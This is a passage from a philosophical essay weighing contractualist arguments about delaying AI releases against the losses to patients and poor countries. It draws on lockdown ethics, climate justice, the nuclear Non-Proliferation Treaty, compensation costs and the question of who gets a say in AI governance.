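- **Guns:** a gun points at each Californian, and each gun has an independent 1-in-40-million chance of firing.
- **Gas:** there is a 1-in-40-million chance that everyone in California will die.

Each case has one expected death, and as far as anyone knows, every resident faces the same risk. Steuwer would protect the Californians in Dust, because the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die, even if we can't name her. In Wheel, nobody is already certain to die when the government decides, so he would let it spare Bob's leg. He calls his view objective ex ante contractualism, because it relies on the chances people really face, even when we don't know who faces them.

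Gas has the same all-or-nothing form as an AI catastrophe, and Steuwer uses it against the ex post view. Ex post contractualists want both to treat cases with equal expected losses alike and to discount unlikely harms. In Wheel, somebody will certainly die, whereas the strongest complaint in Gas is against a 1-in-40-million risk. They can treat the two cases alike only by adding up millions of tiny complaints, which Scanlon refused to do for the football viewers.

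Steuwer's view could greatly strengthen a patient's case against delay. Delay might lower patients' chance of a cure by 0.1 percentage points on average because one in a thousand has a mutation that the AI's drug would target. Doctors don't know which patient has it, but she loses a certain cure, so her complaint counts in full. The same reasoning doesn't equally support the case for delay. Whether a finished AI is dangerous is also a settled fact, and if it is, release dooms everyone, but we don't know that it is dangerous, whereas we know that some patient has the mutation.

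### Distant catastrophes and malaria nets

Longtermists think we often ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) argues that this view conflicts with doubts about adding up different people's complaints. Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay either to treat ten dying patients or to fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in one country. It would save 50 lives in expectation, but would improve each person's chance of survival by at most one in two million. Each of the ten patients will almost certainly die without treatment.

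Judging the case ex post doesn't strengthen the argument for funding the research. The catastrophe kills either 100 million people or nobody, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. If Arthur funds the research, he can't tell the ten patients that he expects to save anyone by letting them die.

Attempts to protect the far future usually have this structure, because we can rarely be confident of changing anything so distant. Curran grants for the sake of argument that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive today. Even so, future people's complaints are weak because we have so little power to help them.

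Rethink Priorities reaches a similar conclusion about charity. It starts with the technician, whose grave harm outweighs any number of trivial ones, and extends the reasoning to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Rethink Priorities argues that we should probably remove Amy's risk, even though removing the others' would save more lives in expectation. It then argues that a donation for malaria nets lowers some poor people's risk of death by much more than a donation to prevent extinction lowers anyone's. A possible future person has an even weaker claim, since that particular person will probably never exist. It concludes that contractualists should prefer the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF).

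This reasoning may have implausible implications. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million residents of a city. The government can either protect them with an engineering project or pay to treat one dying man, Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet contractualism seems to require treating Donald.

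Curran suggests two replies. The first is that a government that protects many cities from many hazards can be almost certain of saving somebody, so the programme as a whole may be justified. But a useless project could then be justified just by being part of a good programme. The second is that measures such as evacuation planning work reliably when a disaster comes, so over a long enough period they will probably save lives. Efforts to shape the far future don't become more reliable with time.

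Restraint on AI is somewhat like the volcano project, since an unreleased AI can't cause a catastrophe, though a rival's AI still might. Refusing every release in a long enough series of risky ones would probably prevent a catastrophe, but it would also deprive many more patients of cures.

### When the danger is large and near

The arguments for Arthur's patients and for malaria nets both depend on how little anyone could change each person's risk. Rethink Priorities concedes that preventing an AI catastrophe would come first if the risk were high enough, we could reduce it by enough, and it threatened people now alive. It doubts that most people believe all three conditions hold, and notes that researchers often assume efforts to prevent extinction might lower the risk by 1 in 10,000.

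For a person with 40 years left, a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk is worth about a day and a half of life. A two-point cut is worth almost ten months, and a twenty-point cut is worth eight years. A child with 70 years ahead would gain 14 years from the twenty-point cut, far more than the three years the patient loses with her ten-point chance of a cure. The child's complaint against release would then be stronger than the patient's, even if different people's complaints could not be added together. Because the child already exists, nobody has to discount her complaint for the chance that she will never be born.

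One donation to a research group will hardly change anyone's risk, whereas a government rule that keeps a dangerous AI off the market could remove much of it. So a contractualist could consistently give her money to the malaria charity and vote for restraint.

### Lockdowns as a parallel

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments imposed heavy burdens on some people to protect others. In September 2020, for example, students at Manchester Metropolitan University could barely leave their accommodation, though most were at very low risk from the virus. John and Curran (2021), in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*, use ex ante contractualism to judge such policies. Their argument is philosophical, so it can't show whether lockdowns worked.

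John and Curran justify restricting the students by the danger they posed to others. Since anyone might carry the virus, they start from a strict lockdown for everybody and let each group propose an exception. Schoolchildren could ask to go back to class because they lose a lot of education and face little danger from the virus. The schools should open if nobody else has a stronger complaint against opening them. Frustration at missing a daily coffee carries no weight when lives are at stake, no matter how many people feel it.

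Delayed cancer diagnosis is the closest parallel to a delayed cure. John and Curran imagine a million older people who each have a complaint of strength 0.4 against ending the lockdown, and 500,000 potential cancer patients who each have a complaint of strength 0.7 against continuing it. Each cancer patient has a stronger complaint than each older person, but John and Curran think the older people's complaints are close enough in strength to be relevant, so they add up the complaints on each side. The total is 400,000 for the older people and 350,000 for the cancer patients, so the lockdown continues. If there were 600,000 cancer patients, their total would be 420,000 and the lockdown would end.

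Unlike the students, who might have infected someone, a dying patient endangers nobody by needing a cure. An AI company that wants to release a risky system is more like the students, so John and Curran's appeal to self-defence justifies restricting the company much better than it justifies the patient's loss. Kugelberg (2021), in *Values for victims and vectors of disease*, adds that John and Curran leave out the value of choice, an account Scanlon designed for deciding when a state may restrict harmful choices. On that account, it would presumably matter whether a delay still left the patient some options, such as trying an experimental drug.

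Regulators could follow the same procedure with AI, starting from full restraint and letting patients propose an exception for specialised medical systems. Suppose the exception raised each patient's chance of a cure by eight percentage points and everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in a million. Each patient's complaint against refusing it would be about 80,000 times as strong as anyone's complaint against granting it. If more than 100,000 patients stood to gain, the exception would also be expected to save more lives than it took.

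## Ways to share the cost of restraint

Exempting specialised medical AI would help some patients while still restraining more dangerous systems. Philosophers have worked on a similar problem in climate policy since the early 1990s. Total greenhouse gas emissions have to fall to protect everyone, but poor people need energy to escape poverty, and much of it still comes from fossil fuels.

The philosopher Henry Shue separates subsistence emissions, which people need to secure their basic right to subsistence, from luxury emissions, which go beyond a minimally adequate level, according to the University of Edinburgh's account of one of his talks, *PTRG 13 Oct 2017* (2017). Subsistence emissions include those from a family burning kerosene to cook dinner, while heating a swimming pool produces luxury emissions. Shue thinks it unfair for some to give up what they need so that others can keep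 their luxuries, according to the Prindle Institute. In a market for emission permits, the pool's owner can outbid the family that cooks with kerosene. Shue drew the distinction in 1992 because market schemes such as cap-and-trade threatened to price the poorest out of energy, according to his later article *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*.

Shue (1994), in *After You*, points out that rich countries were asking people in poor countries, who had never known plenty, to accept emissions far below those of the rich and so limit "their own children's dreams". He argues that countries with an unfairly large share of emissions should start cutting at their own expense, without waiting for an international agreement. He also thinks a fair division of the cost of prevention depends partly on who pays for the damage that happens anyway. Likewise, when AI is held back, a three-year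 wait for a cure is a heavier burden on a district that has to fund its own clinics than on one that gets help.

Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions applies easily to some AI systems. Software that finds tuberculosis on chest X-rays meets a basic need and adds almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe, whereas even the most essential emissions warm the planet. Exempting the poor from restraint can therefore add less risk with AI than with the climate. The distinction is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may both write soft-drink advertisements and advise nurses in Nairobi. If the model itself is dangerous, ending its use for advertisements doesn't make it safer to use for nursing advice.

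### The anti-poverty principle

Darrel Moellendorf has proposed an anti-poverty principle for climate policy, quoted in full in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Moral Challenge of Dangerous Climate Change*. Under this principle, policies and institutions should not impose any costs of climate change or climate policy on the global poor, now or in future generations, if those costs would worsen the prospects for ending poverty and alternative policies would keep the poor from bearing them.

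The equivalent principle for AI would cover the costs of both catastrophe and restraint, so it would apply to complaints against release as well as complaints against restraint. *Climate Change and Poverty* uses the original principle to support limiting warming to 1.5°C, on the ground that climate change is dangerous when it imposes avoidable poverty. Someone who cares about the poor could support strict limits on AI for a similar reason.

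The principle allows restraint that hurts the poor if every alternative would hurt them too. It also protects people from poverty rather than illness, so it wouldn't help a retired teacher in Lyon who dies waiting for a cure. In the fever region, it would apply if the deaths left families without earners, or if the wait held back the region's development in some other way.

Moellendorf defends the principle by saying that everyone has a reason to avoid involuntary poverty, so when somebody has to bear a cost, it is unreasonable to impose it on the poor. The reviewer answers that people also have a reason to avoid paying for the health of millions of strangers, and to put their own families first. If so, sparing the poor might be admirable but not a duty. This objection is strongest when sparing them would be very expensive. If it would cost rich countries little, they would have no good excuse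 for refusing, even if they put their own citizens first in most things.

### Exempting essential tools

A regulator could exempt from restraint any system that does one job, leaves decisions to people and would be hard to repurpose. The tuberculosis software would qualify, as would an app that identifies crop disease from a photograph or a program that teaches children arithmetic. General systems, and any that act on their own, would stay under restraint.

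The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that countries can share useful parts of a dangerous technology while restricting others. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and all its other members give up such weapons. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) reports that 31 countries use nuclear power, while medical and farming uses of nuclear technology are nearly universal. Doctors treat cancer with radiation, and scientists use it to sterilise the insects that spread sleeping sickness. Suppliers control uranium enrichment and spent-fuel reprocessing much more tightly, because either can yield material for a bomb.

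Such a line is harder to draw for AI. A hospital can't enrich uranium with a radiotherapy machine, but a model that designs malaria drugs might also help someone design a poison. The tools in the Nairobi clinic trial and the Benin City school trial both ran on general-purpose models, so an exemption only for single-purpose systems would have excluded them.

A regulator could instead exempt a service. The developer would keep the general model on its own computers and let clinics use it only for medical advice, with a nurse or doctor making each decision. This would protect more of the benefits, but it would leave the clinics dependent on a foreign company. President George W. Bush made a similar offer in 2004, proposing that nuclear suppliers reliably provide reactor fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Some governments saw it as an attempt to deprive them of technology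 they had a right to. A health ministry could reasonably ask for a guarantee that the company won't withdraw the service during a trade dispute.

An exemption also doesn't make a tool affordable, so a rural clinic may still need a free licence or a subsidy to use it. Volvo, for example, let other carmakers use the modern three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959, without paying royalties, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount.

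An exemption also cannot recover the discoveries that only the restrained systems would have made. If Bostrom is right that the great medical gains will come from superintelligence, those discoveries could be most of the loss.

### What the nuclear bargain delivered

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also includes a promise to the countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Under Article IV, members have a right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those able to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

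Rich countries kept part of this promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear work, increased its yearly spending on assistance from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that this is about 50% more growth than inflation, population growth and new members would explain. But the assistance depends on voluntary contributions, which fell to 65% of the target in 1992 and had recovered only to 87.6% by 2004, according to two past and present agency officials in the IAEA Bulletin (2005).

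The assistance also rewarded restraint imperfectly, because the agency chose projects without regard to whether a country had joined the treaty. Some donors, though, preferred treaty members when they gave extra money.

Rich countries promised less technology than the phrase "fullest possible exchange" might suggest. Negotiators rejected amendments that would have created rights to particular technologies, and the United States made clear that its export controls would stay. Developing countries often complain that such controls infringe their rights. Goodman sees little evidence that they do, but he spent thirty years at the US State Department, and the United States is a major supplier. The officials in the IAEA Bulletin thought the agency's assistance had worked well, but they described direct transfers between countries as limited. Some of those transfers were really commercial contracts.

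The nuclear-weapon states also agreed to negotiate towards disarmament, but their record on this is much worse. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'* (Pandey, 2026) argues that the other members have mostly kept their commitments, while the nuclear powers have modernised their arsenals and let arms control collapse. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the five nuclear powers worked together at the treaty's 2026 review conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft outcome.

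The powerful countries gave help that required little of them and largely kept their own advantage. Poor countries that agree to restraint on AI should expect the same unless the agreement specifies amounts, dates and technologies. They would have good reason to worry about any promise by the countries with the strongest AI systems to share those systems later.

### Paying for the wait

Countries that gain most from safety could compensate those that lose most from waiting by funding health programmes that already save lives cheaply. *Our Top Charities* (2025), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimates the average cost of saving a life through four programmes that GiveWell funded between 2022 and 2024. The estimates are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage childhood vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets.

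The table shows how many lives a year's delay in AI might lose and how much it would cost to save that many at the highest of those prices. The first two rows are based on the imagined drug that prevents a fifth of malaria deaths among the people it reaches. The last is based on the assumption that AI would have prevented a tenth of all deaths in Africa.

| What a year's delay holds up | Deaths | Cost of saving as many lives |
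|---|---|---|
| The malaria drug, reaching 40% of those at risk | 49,000 | $270 million |
| The malaria drug, reaching everyone at risk | 122,000 | $670 million |
| AI that prevents a tenth of African deaths | 1.2 million | $6.5 billion |

Even the smallest of these sums is larger than the IAEA's whole budget for assistance in 2024. The larger ones would probably cost more than the table shows, because the cheapest ways of saving lives can absorb only so much money, and reaching the last villages costs more than reaching the first. If the cost of saving a life rose tenfold, the total in the bottom row would be $65 billion. There are certainly enough preventable deaths to address, since GiveWell calculates that 87.5% of young children's deaths in low- and middle-income countries would not happen if children there died at the same rate as those in high-income countries.

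Rich countries could still afford that if restraint made them noticeably safer. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley ask what the United States should spend to reduce the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least five billion people. They use the government's ordinary cost-benefit method and don't rely on the interests of distant generations.

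Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, they think, lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five in nine people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves an expected 181,500 American lives. Officials value small reductions in the risk of death by studying what people pay for safety, and the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses is about $7 million for each life saved. At that figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

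That is well above the $400 billion cost, though the 0.1-point reduction is a judgement rather than a measurement. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, with perhaps $10 billion for AI safety and governance, but the same method can value a reduction in risk from restraint. If delaying AI by a year lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points, then on the same assumptions Americans alone could pay the $65 billion with about a tenth of what the extra safety was worth to them.

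Compensation would be even cheaper in the fever region. The board's review lowers each American's risk of death by one in a million, which saves 330 American lives in expectation and is worth about $2.3 billion at $7 million per life. At GiveWell's highest price per life saved, saving 600 lives elsewhere in the region would cost $3.3 million. The rich would pay far more for their own safety than it costs to save a poor person's life, which strengthens the case for making them pay, even though putting a higher price on their safety can look offensive.

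Moellendorf would divide the costs of climate policy by ability to pay rather than by who caused the problem or who benefits. For AI, dividing costs by ability to pay or by benefit may give similar results, since rich people can pay more and would also pay more for the extra safety. Each rich country would still prefer the others to pay. Shulman and Thornley point out that some measures are too expensive for one country but worthwhile for a coalition that shares the cost. A compensation fund could work the same way.

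They also warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of cures and other goods, and that voters wouldn't support extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. If another year of restraint would hardly lower the risk, a government should end the restraint, even if it could afford to compensate the people who lose by it.

The main weakness of compensation is that donors can stop paying. In early 2025, stop-work orders, frozen payments and cancelled projects disrupted foreign aid for health. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* lists 25 grants, worth $53 million in total, that GiveWell approved in response to urgent needs the cuts had created. A government could also relabel existing aid, for example by cutting its malaria budget and announcing the same sum as compensation for restraint on AI. To prevent both problems, rich countries could put new money into an independent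 fund and agree what counts as their existing aid before restraint begins.

### Whether payment can answer the complaint

Before anyone knows who will die during the board's review, a government can compensate residents for the added risk by pairing the review with clinics that lower each resident's risk of death by more than the review raises it. This responds to the objection that money can't compensate the dead, and that someone who dies during the review gains nothing from a mosquito net that saves a stranger. It also means nobody has to decide what sum of money a resident's life is worth.

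Also, the $7 million figure comes from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death of around 1 in 10,000, so it doesn't imply that anyone would accept $7 million to be killed.

This answer fails for someone who is already dying. A lower risk of malaria is no use to the woman who will die in 2038 once she is ill. A government should let her try an experimental drug, pay for good care and support her children after her death, but this wouldn't give her back thirty years of life. She has a complaint that compensation can't remove, even if the delay is right on balance.

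A second objection is that compensation cannot justify a policy if nobody pays it. Economists often count a policy as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. The sums above show only that rich countries could pay. Neither that ability nor Dworkin's hypothetical contract gives a family in the fever region any actual support.

The objection is right, and the anti-poverty principle helps to explain why. If the poor can be compensated for restraint, then restraint without compensation leaves them with a loss they would otherwise have been spared, so the principle requires rich countries to pay. Those countries' failure to pay doesn't justify an AI company in releasing a dangerous system, since this would expose the same poor people to a catastrophe.

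If rich countries keep refusing to pay, the realistic choice is between unpaid restraint and release. Which is better for the poor depends on how much danger the restraint removes. In the table's bottom row, a year's delay leads to 1.2 million deaths in Africa. The delay saves as many Africans in expectation if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.08 percentage points. If it lowers that risk by two percentage points, it saves about 32 million, so unpaid restraint could still be much better for the poor than release, although they would have good reason to resent the countries that refused to pay. If it lowers the risk by only one in a million, it saves about 1,600 Africans, and they would be far better off with release.

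### A say in when restraint begins and ends

A poor country could receive exemptions and generous payments and still have no say in how long to wait. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish between a claim to benefit from a technology and a right to a say in governing it. A dispute over solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space) shows why the difference matters.

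In 2016 Joshua Horton and David Keith argued that concern for the global poor creates a duty to research solar geoengineering, though other considerations could override it. They said climate change is unfair because it harms the poor most, although the emissions that cause it have mainly benefited the rich. Cutting emissions won't reduce the harm much in the near term, and it raises energy costs, which already take a larger share of poor people's budgets. Adapting to a hotter climate works only locally and costs more than poor communities can easily afford. Solar geoengineering would be cheap and work globally. Horton and Keith said that opposing the research meant "effectively condemning developing countries" to suffer for activities that had mainly benefited others.

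Advocates of faster AI say that restraint abandons the poor, and Horton and Keith make much the same argument for research on climate engineering. In *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'*, Hourdequin (2018) replies that justice requires more than a fair distribution of benefits. People should also have a say in decisions that significantly affect them, and others should take their views seriously. Horton and Keith cite no evidence that the global poor want the research and suggest no way of asking them. Hourdequin considers this paternalistic because it means acting for people's supposed good without their consent.

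She also questions what Horton and Keith treat as fixed, such as rich countries' unwillingness to pay for enough adaptation in poor ones. If rich countries care so little, it is hard to see why they would put the needs of the poor at the center of a system for controlling the climate. Developing the technology could also change the balance of power before anyone used it, just as having nuclear weapons can give a country influence even if it never fires them.

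Hourdequin draws on interviews by Wylie Carr and Christopher Preston with people in the South Pacific, the North American Arctic and sub-Saharan Africa. Many of them didn't reject geoengineering research outright. They worried most that it could further weaken their communities' control over their own affairs, and one said it was "scary as hell to be dependent on some other person" for the weather.

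A right to participate doesn't settle whether the research should go ahead. Svoboda et al. (2019), in *The Potential for Climate Engineering with Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol*, accept that this form of solar geoengineering carries its own risks of injustice, but they see a strong case for continued research, especially into how it might reduce the injustice that emissions cause. Horton and Keith could also reply that people suffer while others design a fair process. This has some force, but it is a better argument for starting the process early than for skipping it.

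Hourdequin's criticism applies to both sides of the argument about AI. A company that releases a dangerous system for the sake of the poor makes the decision for them, and so does a government that withholds it. Her worry about power also applies to limits on access. If a few countries keep the strongest models for themselves, they gain influence over everyone else, even if they never misuse the models.

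Poor countries could have a voice through an international council that decides when restraint begins, which tools are exempt and what tests a system must pass before restraint ends. Restraint would expire on a fixed date unless the council renewed it. Surveys suggest that people in poor countries are more hopeful about AI, so these countries might vote for less restraint than rich ones want.

The voting rule would matter a great deal. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty try to make decisions by consensus at their review conferences. In 2026, diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks and failed to agree on an outcome, partly because the United States and Iran disagreed over one paragraph. This was the third conference in a row to fail, and the next is in 2031.

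If an AI council required unanimous decisions, one country could prolong restraint forever when ending it took a vote, or end it and put everybody else in danger when renewing it took a vote. A better rule might require two-thirds of all members and a majority of the poorest ones to approve each renewal. The countries with the most advanced AI might refuse to join on those terms, and a council without them could do little.

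A vote can also be unfair if the voters are desperate. Shue asks how wealth would have to be distributed before countries could bargain fairly over the climate. A government that can't pay its nurses might accept ten more years of restraint in return for a small grant. Rich countries should therefore commit the compensation before the vote and pay it however poor countries vote. Even then, a health minister in the capital may know little about how the wait harms a remote district.

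Hourdequin doubts that surveys and consultations are enough when experts have already set the terms. She wants the people who bear the burdens to have a real part in the research. In the fever region, this could mean training and paying local doctors to sit on the board that reviews the medical AI. They would see the dosing recommendation on the first day and could ask which of the checks planned for the four weeks were likely to find anything.
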